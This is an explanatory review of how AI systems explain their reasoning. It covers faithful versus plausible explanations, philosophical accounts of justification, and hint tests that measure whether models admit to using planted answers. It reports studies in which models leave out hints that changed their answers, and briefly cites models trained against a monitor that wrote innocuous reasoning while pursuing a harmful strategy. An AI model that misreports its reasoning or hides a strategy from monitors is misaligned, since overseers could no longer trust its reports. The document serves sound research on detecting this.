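# Explainability of AI Reasoning in Philosophical and Scientific Texts

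## How an AI system reaches a conclusion and how it explains one

Explainability is the extent to which people can find out how an AI system arrived at its output. MYCIN, a research program from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, applied rules that its programmers had written by hand, and it could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis on request. Today's AI systems write proofs, research reports and philosophical arguments whose conclusions rest on long chains of reasoning, but they have no such list of rules to show. Readers have to decide whether the system has accounted for its conclusion. An account is whatever a system offers to support or explain a conclusion, whether that is the working it writes while reaching the conclusion, an explanation it gives later on request, citations, or a formal proof.

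### From text to answer

The systems that write these texts are language models. Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) in a fixed vocabulary coming next. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (Højer, 2025) outlines the steps. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and adds information about its position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings information from earlier positions into the list at a given position, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each list separately. After the last layer, a final operation converts the list at the end of the text into the probabilities $p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$, where $x_t$ is the next token and $x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}$ are the tokens so far. After "The cat", for example, "sat" might have the highest probability.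 The software picks a token, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one word position. Some reasoning happens entirely in the activations. For example, a model asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands can answer "Paris" without writing out any steps. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on this kind of reasoning. In some experiments, early layers identified the linking item (here, France) and later layers used it to reach the answer. Models also take shortcuts. "Eiffel Tower" and "Paris" occur together so often that a model could give the same answer without identifying France. In one study in the survey, performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the researchers removed such shortcuts.

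The number of layers in a model limits how many steps fit into a single pass. Chain of thought, the text a model writes on the way to its answer, gets round that limit because each token brings another pass through all the layers, and later passes can draw on the earlier text. The text becomes an external memory, like the carried digits in a long multiplication. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model typically writes out Pythagoras's theorem, finds that the third side is 13 cm and adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

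Written reasoning can be part of a model's computation, but it is rarely all of it. Pan and colleagues describe a model that worked directly from question to answer while also following the written steps; the two routes met in later layers. Other experimenters replaced the steps with strings of dots, and models still solved some complex problems, which suggests that the extra passes through the model can matter more than the words. Barez and colleagues conclude that a single step-by-step account can capture at most one of the many pathways running at once. They acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from smaller models, but larger ones share the basic architecture.

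When a model is asked to explain an answer it has already given, it generates the explanation token by token, just as it generated the answer. Attention gives the model some access to activations from earlier in the conversation, which may carry traces of the original computation, but nothing in the procedure ensures that the explanation matches them. Many products also show only a summary of the model's written reasoning and withhold the original. A reader can assess the argument in the summary, but evidence that the full written reasoning is reliable does not automatically apply to the summary.

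### What training rewards

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it by people, which contains a great many explanations both good and bad. They then commonly add reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. For a question $x$ the model generates reasoning $z$ and an answer $y$, and a checker compares $y$ with the correct answer $y^*$. In the simplest version the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

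$$R(x, z, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = y^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The reasoning $z$ does not appear on the right-hand side. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this kind of training therefore reinforces whatever reasoning preceded a correct answer. The reward is no higher when the reasoning accurately reports how the system reached that answer.

Training a model on outcomes alone can improve its answers while making its reasoning worse. In chess experiments in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026), such training improved the model's choice of moves, but the error in its win-rate estimates rose by up to 112% and the internal consistency of its reasoning fell by up to 69%. The same pattern appeared in mathematics. Outcome training can also produce reasoning that has little to do with the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or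 Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and cut the written reasoning short at successive points to see how much the answer depended on it. For their main three-billion-parameter model, the dependence fell on 19 of the 40. On the tasks where the written reasoning ended up both unused and uninformative, a model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, did about as well.

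Outcome rewards do not necessarily push models towards false reports. When a problem needs the intermediate steps, rewarding the answer indirectly rewards the steps too. Yu and colleagues found that the reasoning reliably came to matter more on tasks where accuracy rose by over 50 points. They could also fix the weak cases, either by using a small set of good worked examples before the reinforcement learning or by adding a reward for reasoning that influences the answer and points clearly to it. The chess researchers instead rewarded intermediate claims that a program could verify, which makes the claims about chess more accurate but leaves open whether they led to the move.

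### What caused the conclusion, and what justifies it

The word "why" is ambiguous enough to hide this difference. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, ask why a certain car is red. It may be red because it reflects light of certain wavelengths, because someone painted it red, or because the dealer had no other colour in stock. All three answers can be true at once, and which one explains anything depends on who is asking and what they want to do with the answer. Someone who asks why an AI system concluded that a theorem holds may want to know what in the system produced the conclusion, or may want a justification, meaning reasons to believe the theorem regardless of who or what reached that conclusion.

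The triangle shows that a good justification for an answer can be very different from a true account of how the model reached it. Suppose the prompt includes an answer key, and the model copies "30 cm" from it and then writes out the Pythagorean derivation. The derivation is sound, so anyone who follows it has excellent grounds for believing that the perimeter is 30 cm, but a false idea of where the model got the number. Now suppose that another model multiplies the legs, halves the product, gets 30, and truthfully reports these steps. It has calculated the area, which for this triangle happens to be the same number in square centimetres as the perimeter is in centimetres. The answer is right and the report is true, but the report gives no reason to believe the answer. The report is still useful, because a reader can tell from it that for legs of 3 cm and 4 cm the same model would answer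 6 when the perimeter is 12.

A causal account therefore mostly helps predict how the system will answer other questions, while a justification mostly helps judge whether this particular conclusion is true. Barez and colleagues discuss a medical case similar to the copied answer, in which a model takes a correct diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation helps a doctor understand and verify the diagnosis, but it can also hide a systematic error that will show up when a patient resembles the earlier cases but has a different disease.

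### Faithful and plausible

Researchers distinguished plausible explanations from faithful ones before chain of thought became common. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), who did not coin the terms, criticized work on explaining language software for conflating the two qualities and argued that researchers must state which one they are measuring. They gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

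Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation is good measures its plausibility, not whether it accurately describes what the model did, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation have to be accurate to help people make better decisions. They imagine a system that highlights the words supposedly behind each of its outputs, but in fact highlights random content words when the output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust outputs with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight was false as an account of what the model had done.

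They also called perfect faithfulness a "unicorn", because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, and they proposed judging faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. Researchers still disagree about how to treat omissions. Barez and colleagues allow a faithful explanation to skip incidental detail but require it to identify every causally important factor. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that an explanation that leaves out an influence may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since turning a distributed computation into prose always involves compression. An explanation can be faithful in what it reports and still be incomplete because it leaves out a factor that mattered. Both failures matter to a reader, because omitting a single factor, such as the answer key in the triangle example, can make an accurate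 set of steps misleading.

### The comparison with people

People give unfaithful explanations too. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. Position had a large effect, and people preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when giving reasons, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had played a part.

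In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later answered questions such as one asking them to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers (here, Tide) from 10% to 20%. The students could recall nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

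Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer questions about the causes of their own responses from general theories about what plausibly causes what, and that when an answer is correct, it is because the theory happened to fit. In one experiment that supports this especially well, students read a passage from a novel, some with certain descriptions cut. The cuts made no detectable difference to the emotional effect, yet readers of the full text insisted that the descriptions had heightened it. Readers of the cut text predicted almost exactly the effects that the others reported, so those who had read the descriptions knew no more about their effect than those who were guessing. A language model's after-the-fact explanation may also come from everyday theories about causes, since its training text is full of them.

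Nisbett and Wilson's study supports a narrower conclusion than its fame suggests. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called it perhaps the most cited article in the recent history of consciousness studies and noted that no experimental programme was continuing it. Nisbett and Wilson admitted to choosing situations where they expected people to be wrong, though they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study shows ignorance of what caused a decision, which is different from ignorance of the deciding itself. This distinction may defend introspection, but it helps little if someone wants to know what caused a conclusion, because they are looking for influences that the reasoner didn't notice.

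The strongest evidence that people can accurately report what influenced their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then said how much weight they had given each attribute. For each person, the researchers correlated these stated weights with weights estimated from the choices. The correlations averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy judged the weights less accurately than that person did. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The participants had the possible influences listed in front of them, whereas nobody choosing stockings would think of position, so the two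 sets of results are compatible. Self-reports seem to be good for some kinds of influence and bad for others, and a listener can't tell which kind is involved from how confident the speaker sounds.

People also give unfaithful explanations, which partly excuses models that do the same. An unfaithful explanation from either does not prove deceit or refute the conclusion. Mathematicians' published proofs, for example, seldom record how they found them, and readers accept this. Barez and colleagues give three reasons why the comparison does not excuse models entirely. First, people in critical fields are cross-examined against documents and other evidence, while many users accept a model's written reasoning without checking it. Second, developers can train a model, deliberately or accidentally, to keep an objective out of its text, and people do not normally undergo such training. Third, law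 and morality forbid inspecting a person's thoughts at will, but nothing comparable protects a model's activations.

The first reason is really an argument for checking, and a proof that passes a careful check does not need an accurate account of how it was found. The other two reasons matter more where no such check exists, or where someone intends to rely on the system again. Even there, current tools do not fully provide the benefit described in the third reason, since Barez and colleagues concede that many of them do not scale to the most advanced models.

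### Four jobs for the reader

Someone with an AI-written argument must first decide what an explanation of it should contain, which depends on how they will use the argument. A mathematician who wants to cite one theorem needs a justification for it. A hospital that will run thousands of cases through the same model also needs to know what determines the model's answers.

When the cause of a model's conclusion matters, researchers need to test whether its explanation is faithful, because reading the explanation more closely won't show this. In a hint test, for instance, they put a clue to an answer in the question and check whether the model's explanation acknowledges it.

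A conclusion needs to be checked separately from its explanation, by the standards of its field. A proof can sometimes be translated into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Readers can check an empirical claim against data and sources, but there is often no agreed method for checking a philosophical thesis.

Last, an account is checkable only if its form lets a competent person find its errors with the time and knowledge available. For example, a correct proof of four hundred pages is of little help to a referee who has only an afternoon to review it.

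## Deciding what the account must contain

An explanation of what produced a conclusion can give a rough sketch of the causes or include everything that mattered. Barez and colleagues require the latter. They set four conditions for written reasoning to count as a faithful explanation: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Their example of a triangle problem, with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm and a perimeter of 30 cm, helps distinguish the conditions.

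### Four conditions for a faithful explanation

Causal relevance requires each step to make a difference to the answer. A researcher can test a step by replacing it with its opposite. If the model still answers 30 cm after "the third side is 13 cm" is changed to "the third side is not 13 cm", the original step did not affect the answer. Barez and colleagues also describe a model that writes that the third side is 16 cm and then, without correcting this, adds 13 cm to the other two sides. The answer is right, but following the written steps would give 33 cm.

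Causal dependence requires the conclusion to come from the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains a false hint, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model may apply Pythagoras's theorem correctly, copy the false sum into its last step and answer 32 cm without mentioning the hint. Its earlier steps are true, but they are not the reason for the answer. Barez and colleagues think causal dependence may still hold in the 16 cm example, because working out a third side was part of reaching the answer.

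A complete explanation discloses every factor that was critical to the conclusion, so an explanation that omits the hint fails this condition too. It does not have to describe every internal operation. Perhaps the model also recognised 5, 12 and 13 as a set of sides that often occurs in textbooks. An explanation that left this out would be thin, but a reader could still learn a good deal from it about how the model handles such problems, provided the written steps contributed to the conclusion.

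Soundness requires the reasoning to be correct by the standards of its field, and the sum in the hint fails this condition. Barez and colleagues say that the condition is not strict, because a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. The first statement is better. If faithfulness required soundness, a model that truthfully reported calculating the area instead of the perimeter would count as unfaithful, even though the reader could learn from its report exactly what went wrong. Soundness should therefore be required of the justification, and the other three conditions of the causal account.

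Soundness is also the condition that readers can best check from the text alone. The jump from 16 cm to 13 cm and the false sum are both visible, but the use of an answer key that gives the correct 30 cm would not show in the text. A clean derivation is therefore weak evidence that the other conditions hold.

Barez and colleagues also describe a looser standard, under which every written step must have contributed to the answer but other important factors may be missing. That is enough for finding a faulty step, but not for predicting what the model will do when the next prompt contains a hint.

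### How many papers depend on faithful reasoning

Researchers often treat written reasoning as a causal account without testing whether it is one. To estimate how often, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers as of June 2025 that mentioned chain of thought in the abstract and ran to at least eight pages. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, read up to 12,000 characters of excerpts from each paper and assigned it to one of five levels:

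- **L0:** the paper makes no claim that written reasoning helps people understand the model.
- **L1:** it makes such a claim only in passing, and deleting the words would change nothing else.
- **L2:** it shows the reasoning to people as an explanation, but its main results do not rest on it.
- **L3:** its method depends on the reasoning, for example because the researchers diagnose a model's errors by reading it.
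- **L4:** a claim about safety or readiness for use depends on the reasoning.

To separate L3 and L4 from the rest, GPT-4o had to identify which of the paper's claims would be false if written reasoning did not reflect a model's computation.

GPT-4o placed 18.6% of the papers at L3 and 3.1% at L4, so 21.7% had main claims that needed the reasoning to be faithful. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), though these are small samples. The share did not decline over the period.

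The 21.7% figure is probably too high as a count of explicit claims. A human reader classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, and the two agreed to within one level on 80% of them. GPT-4o put ten papers at L3 or L4 that the human reader did not. This was nearly always because the researchers used written reasoning inside their method, for instance as a training signal, without claiming that it explained anything. If the sample resembled the whole set, GPT-4o would have put about 22 of the 100 papers at those levels, so the human reader rejected almost half of them. Even so, about one paper in ten would be relying on an untested assumption. Specialists seem to rely on it less, since only 20 of the 276 papers whose central goal was interpretability used written reasoning as the means of interpretation.

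### How much an explanation may leave out

Some philosophers think these conditions are too demanding. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that give up completeness (an exhaustive account of a system's workings) for intelligibility. He focuses on systems that classify cases, such as those that score prisoners' risk of reoffending, and on people who want to judge whether a decision was justified. He argues that a brief explanation is often good enough for these people if it allows accurate predictions of what the system will do with other inputs.

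People already accept such explanations from each other. A council that bans tall buildings explains its decision better by stating the two or three considerations that influenced the majority than by scanning its members' brains before the vote. Zerilli sees no reason to hold a machine in the same role to a different standard. He cites an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The explanation "There was snow, so it was a wolf" leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it lets anyone who knows what a wolf is see that the reason is bad.

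A convincing explanation does not meet Zerilli's standard unless it also predicts correctly. The Pythagorean explanation of the triangle answer implies that the answer would stay at 30 cm if the hint changed, so the explanation fails if the answer changes to match the hint.

Accurate prediction is still not enough for every purpose. Zerilli considers a risk model that uses age and criminal record, both of which correlate with race. An explanation that gave race as the reason for a high score would be somewhat misleading, but he would value it if it predicted scores accurately. He may be right where someone wants to challenge the model's effects, but the explanation would mislead an engineer trying to repair the model, because the model has no race variable.

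The argument also does not fully apply to systems that write proofs and essays. Zerilli assumes that the systems he discusses are too simple to have deceptive motives. But Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained against a monitor learned to write innocuous reasoning while carrying out a harmful strategy. An explanation that predicts such a model's behaviour on ordinary questions may therefore fail on the questions that matter most. Also, a risk model scores thousands of similar prisoners, so researchers can count how often an explanation predicts the score, but a single long proof has no comparable set of cases.

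Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need a deeper explanation, for instance when a system malfunctions or relies on a correlation that makes no sense to them. One system found that pneumonia patients with asthma were more likely to recover, probably because hospitals treat them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that the system used asthma could not tell whether to follow its advice. The doctor would need to know how hospitals treat these patients rather than how the system works internally.

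Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the philosophy of science to defend simplified explanations. Scientists use idealisations, deliberate falsehoods that make a subject easier to understand, such as treating a pendulum as frictionless. Fleisher argues that an explanation of an AI system can likewise give real understanding without being perfectly faithful. Barez and colleagues cite this argument with approval and ask only for an idealised model of the causes. The remaining dispute between the two sides is therefore over which omissions are harmless.

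Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, takes up that problem. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had objected that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong" and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. Sullivan answers that science has never required strict truth, but asks what separates a successful idealisation from a deceptive distortion. Sullivan looks for the answer in the norms and practices around a model's limits and proper use, which seems the right place. A physicist who ignores friction knows what is missing and roughly when it will matter, whereas the reader of an AI system's explanation usually knows neither. In the triangle problem, an explanation can fairly leave out that the model recognised a familiar set of sides, as long as the recognition and the calculation lead to the same answer, but it can't fairly leave out the hint, because the hint decided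 the answer.

### Beliefs, goals and credences

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) wants explanations to state a system's beliefs, goals and credences (how probable it takes various things to be). A list of active concepts would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" are active both in a system that represents "kill humans" and in one that represents "don't kill humans". Identifying the whole proposition would not be enough either. A system may represent that banks often deny loans to some group either because it believes this happens or because that is its goal.

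The ideal is a running log of such states. In Chalmers's sketch of one for chess, the system has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that moving its queen to a certain square will win, adopts that move as a goal and makes it. A fuller log would link each state to the earlier ones that helped produce it. For the triangle problem, it would show whether "the perimeter is 32 cm" came from the sum in the prompt or from the calculation. For a philosophical essay, it could separate the premises the system accepts from those it only supposes for the sake of argument, a distinction the prose may leave unclear.

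Even if AI systems have no beliefs, as critics may object, Chalmers argues that the log only has to record states that play a similar role. A thermostat, for example, can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim for 70 without having a mind. The practical difficulties are harder to answer. A full log might never end, since a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*, and someone would have to decide which entries are worth keeping.

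Chalmers also found no existing method that could produce the log. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that reads information from a model's activations, to tell whether there is a black piece on a given square of an Othello board. But they generally need a separate probe for each proposition, and they need to know the right answers to train it. Written reasoning is already in sentences, but Chalmers considers it often unfaithful and probably very incomplete. The log is therefore a goal for researchers, and readers cannot reasonably demand it yet. Even a perfect log would record how confident the system was in a theorem without giving anyone else a reason to believe it.

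### Reasons for a conclusion without its causes

Perhaps people who ask for an explanation seldom want causes. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, give the example of a parent who asks a child to explain throwing a rock at a window. The parent wants to know why the child thought throwing it was acceptable, not how the child bent down and picked it up. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), by contrast, applies a causal standard to language models. It argues that a true explanation of an output would have to refer to things like the training data or activations that produced it, and that a model asked to explain itself only runs again.

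That is a fair account of the mechanism, but the mechanism matters less when the reader can inspect the reason. Suppose a model rejects a proof and, when someone asks why, points to a gap in the third lemma. The reader can check for the gap without knowing what led the model to reject the proof. But finding the gap doesn't show that the model would have accepted the proof without it, because that is a claim about what caused the rejection.

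Babic and colleagues build a broader theory on a similar distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which actually count in favour of the act. In their example, John gives blood because he may have caught a disease and knows that the blood service will test for it. This explains the donation but does not justify it, since he could have gone to his doctor without putting anyone else at risk. They argue that people need normative reasons for the decisions an AI system makes about them.

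Babic and colleagues conclude that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Patients trust paracetamol although nobody fully understands how it works. But a program for allocating donor organs might be fully transparent and still penalise patients who drive red sports cars, and anyone who understood it would trust it less. Babic and colleagues care instead that a system is reliable and that people can justify its decisions.

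Babic and colleagues compare this with an appeals court, which reviews the reasons in a trial judge's opinion without asking what actually led the judge to the decision. The comparison suits a proof, which a reader can check from the page alone, better than it suits a research report. An American appeals court typically takes the facts as the trial court found them, but nobody has established the facts in advance for the reader of an AI-written report. If the system invented a measurement, good reasoning from that measurement does not support the report's conclusion. Babic and colleagues also make an exception for a judge who took a bribe, so they accept that the cause of a decision sometimes matters.

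Their theory is also about decisions, which they justify by weighing benefits and harms and by applying moral principles. A good moral case for an allocation of kidneys is not evidence that a factual claim is true. But the distinction between the two kinds of reason also applies to factual claims, because evidence for a claim is a normative reason to believe it.

In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) argues that concern for outcomes also favours explainability, since people often make the final decision after seeing a system's output. He is replying to critics who think a sufficiently accurate system needs no explanation because it leads to better outcomes. In one study he cites, people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. They got 53.9% right, compared with 55.5% for people without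 the system, because they usually kept their first answer when the system disagreed. In another study, recruiters did worse and put in less effort with a system that was 85% accurate than with one that was 75% accurate. Buijsman thinks explanations would help people judge when to follow a system, contest its decisions and keep mistakes from recurring.

The evidence on the first of these benefits is mixed. Buijsman concedes that common types of explanation, such as scores for how much each input counted, brought little or no improvement. Explanations did better in a few studies where researchers had designed them to make the answer easier to check. Those results favour giving readers a justification they can check over giving them a causal history. The history matters more to someone who wants to prevent a mistake from recurring, who has to find out what produced it. Buijsman does not claim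 that people need an explanation to be justified in believing a system's output.

He proposes keeping opaque systems at some distance from the final decision. One medical system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests for patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but does not say whether they have it. Doctors can then explain their diagnosis entirely by test results they understand. A mathematician who gets an idea from a model and works out the proof independently is in a similar position.

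### What different claims require

How much a reader needs to know about what caused an AI system's conclusion depends largely on whether the reader can check the conclusion another way. In mathematics the reader often can, since a correct proof justifies a theorem no matter who found it. If the system gives only an answer, or a sketch with gaps the reader cannot fill, confidence has to rest on the system's reliability. Mathematicians also want to understand why a theorem holds, but that is different from knowing why a model asserted it.

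For empirical claims, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that people can trust science based on AI without full transparency, because conclusions drawn from observation are uncertain even when people do all the work. This is a good reason not to demand every cause. Some of the history, though, is part of the evidence. Suppose a system tests 20 independent hypotheses, all of them false, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. The probability that at least one passes is

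$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

A report on the one that passed could describe its data and calculations accurately and still mislead a reader who did not know about the other 19.

Philosophical and interpretive claims seldom have a decisive test. Readers can weigh the arguments and quoted passages without knowing how the model arrived at them, but a reader who cannot weigh everything may give some credit to the model's conclusion. How the model reached its conclusion matters most when the reader cannot check that conclusion independently. If the model would have defended the opposite thesis just as ably for a user who seemed to prefer it, its conclusion is no evidence for either thesis.

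| Kind of claim | What justifies it | What a reader needs to see | When the causal history matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | A correct proof from accepted assumptions | The exact statement, the definitions and enough steps to check the proof | Rarely, once someone has checked the proof; much more when the system gives only an answer or a sketch |
| Empirical | Data and methods that support the claim, with an honest estimate of the uncertainty | The data, the sources and the analysis, including analyses that the system tried and left out | Always, for how the system gathered and selected the evidence; otherwise mainly when nobody can repeat the work |
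| Philosophical or interpretive | Arguments that survive objections, or a reading that fits the text better than its rivals | The premises, the best objections and the relevant passages in context | When the reader gives weight to the model's verdict as well as its arguments |

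## Testing an explanation by changing the question

To find out what caused an AI system's conclusion, researchers can change a detail in the question and ask again. If the answer reliably changes too, the detail mattered, and an explanation that leaves it out is missing a cause. The most common version of this method is the hint test.

### How a hint test works

Researchers first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again in a fresh conversation, with a hint that favours a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They keep only the cases where the answer moves to the hinted option, because elsewhere there may be no influence to admit. Finally, they count how many explanations in these cases credit the hint:

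$$\text{admission rate} = \frac{\text{answers that moved to the hint, with an explanation that credits it}}{\text{all answers that moved to the hint}}.$$

The explanation is usually the model's written reasoning. Most hints point to a wrong option because a model could reach the right one without the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions with four options each, and 240 answers change to the hinted option. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 60 of these cases, the admission rate is 60/240, or 25%.

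Some of those answers would have moved anyway, because software usually picks a model's words with some randomness. To estimate how many, the researchers can ask all 1,000 questions a second time without a hint. Suppose 40 answers move to the option that the hint would have named. The hint then accounts for about 200 of the 240 moves, and if all 60 mentions belong to those 200, the corrected rate is

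$$\frac{60}{240 - 40} = 30\%.$$

But a model can mention a hint without having needed it. If the model mentioned the hint in all 40 cases where its answer changed by chance, it did so in only 20 of the 200 cases where the hint changed its answer, which is 10%. The control therefore puts the rate between 10% and 30%.

A control is still necessary with the randomness turned off, because any added sentence can change a close decision. A stricter control puts an irrelevant sentence where the hint would be. The hinted option should also vary at random, since models can favour certain options whatever the question. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) found that such preferences had distorted a different measure of faithfulness.

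### What hint tests have found

Turpin and colleagues applied the method to chain of thought in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answer was always in the same position. These features systematically changed the answers of the models of the time but rarely appeared in the models' reasoning.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models trained to reason at length before answering. When Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint added to the question, its reasoning mentioned the hint about 25% of the time. The figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

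Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. Five of the hints added text: a professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the hinted option in an earlier conversation, an answer key in metadata tags, a note on what the automatic grader expected, and an answer supposedly obtained by unauthorised access. The sixth reordered the options to put the hinted one first. In 10,276 cases the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 69.7% of these it acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to model size.

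Models acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. They acknowledged the unauthorised answer 79.4% of the time, the grader's expectation 77.7%, the professor's opinion 53.9%, and their own supposed earlier answer 35.5%. The low rate for opinions is a problem for anyone who asks for a philosophical judgement, because opinions are the most likely influence in such a conversation.

DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests three reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the scoring was more generous. The study ran each question once without a hint, with randomness set to zero, and had no control for chance moves, so some of the 10,276 moves may have had causes other than the hint.

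Models often acknowledged the hint in their reasoning but not in their final answer, so a reader who sees only the answer will miss most of these admissions. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised, though final answers may be too short to include most of the reasoning.

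### What counts as an admission

In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways:

- Keyword patterns, such as "the professor suggested", found an admission in 74.4%.
- The same patterns, followed by a panel of three language models for the cases without a match, found one in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer, found one in 69.7%.

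The gap was widest for the professor's opinion, where the panel method counted an admission in 97.3% of the 2,034 cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the panel method counted one, and in two cases only Sonnet did. Nearly all the models had mentioned the professor, but often without giving the professor's view as their reason. The two methods also ranked the models differently. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B came first by the panel method and seventh by Sonnet's judgement.

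Sonnet's standard is closer to what a causal account requires. A model that writes "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then produces a slanted argument for C has mentioned the hint but misreported its role. Still, a mention can be enough to warn a reader that the prompt contained a suggestion. Under either standard, percentages from studies that scored differently can't safely be compared, and Young recommends reporting a range.

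The automatic judges also make mistakes. In their own hint tests, Zaman and Srivastava found that their judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the admissions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When admissions are rare, a judge can agree with people most of the time by always answering "no".

Asking models to report hints can also make them report hints that aren't there. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) told 11 models to look for hints and state whether they would follow them. The models reported every hint in the main experiment, but in a control without any hints, they still reported one 68.2% of the time. The instruction also lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow the hints.

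Mehta also asked models that had not been given this instruction whether they had noticed a hint, putting the question after they had answered. They answered yes 99.4% of the time, which Mehta takes to mean that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the question was leading, and the hint was still in the conversation, where the model could find it. The replies are themselves after-the-fact explanations, so they cannot establish what the model noticed while it was answering.

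A system can get a perfect score even if its model is no more likely to credit the hints it uses. Software can delete any hint that the explanation does not credit and then ask the question again, so that the only answers still following a hint are those that credit it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that this method scores 100% if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt and a second model correctly recognises credited hints. The method would be a useful safeguard against the hints it catches, but the score would not measure the rest of the explanation.

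### Is an omitted hint unfaithful or just missing?

Zaman and Srivastava accept that models often leave hints out of their reasoning. In their tests of three small models, the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where the hint changed the answer. But they argue that such reasoning may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Other tests, which alter the reasoning itself, often classified the same texts as faithful.

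If a model leaves out the hint only for lack of space or by selection, some of its other attempts at the question should mention it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore sampled 128 responses to each question and computed faithful@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts mentions the hint. If *n* responses moved to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, then

$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

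averaged over the questions. The fraction is the chance that *k* responses drawn from the *n* all leave the hint out.

Google's small Gemma model approached 90% at 16 attempts with the professor hint, while two of Meta's small Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference to any of the three when answers were planted in metadata or marked by black squares. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise as a sign that the explanations were incomplete, and the lack of improvement as a sign that the model cannot report those hints at all.

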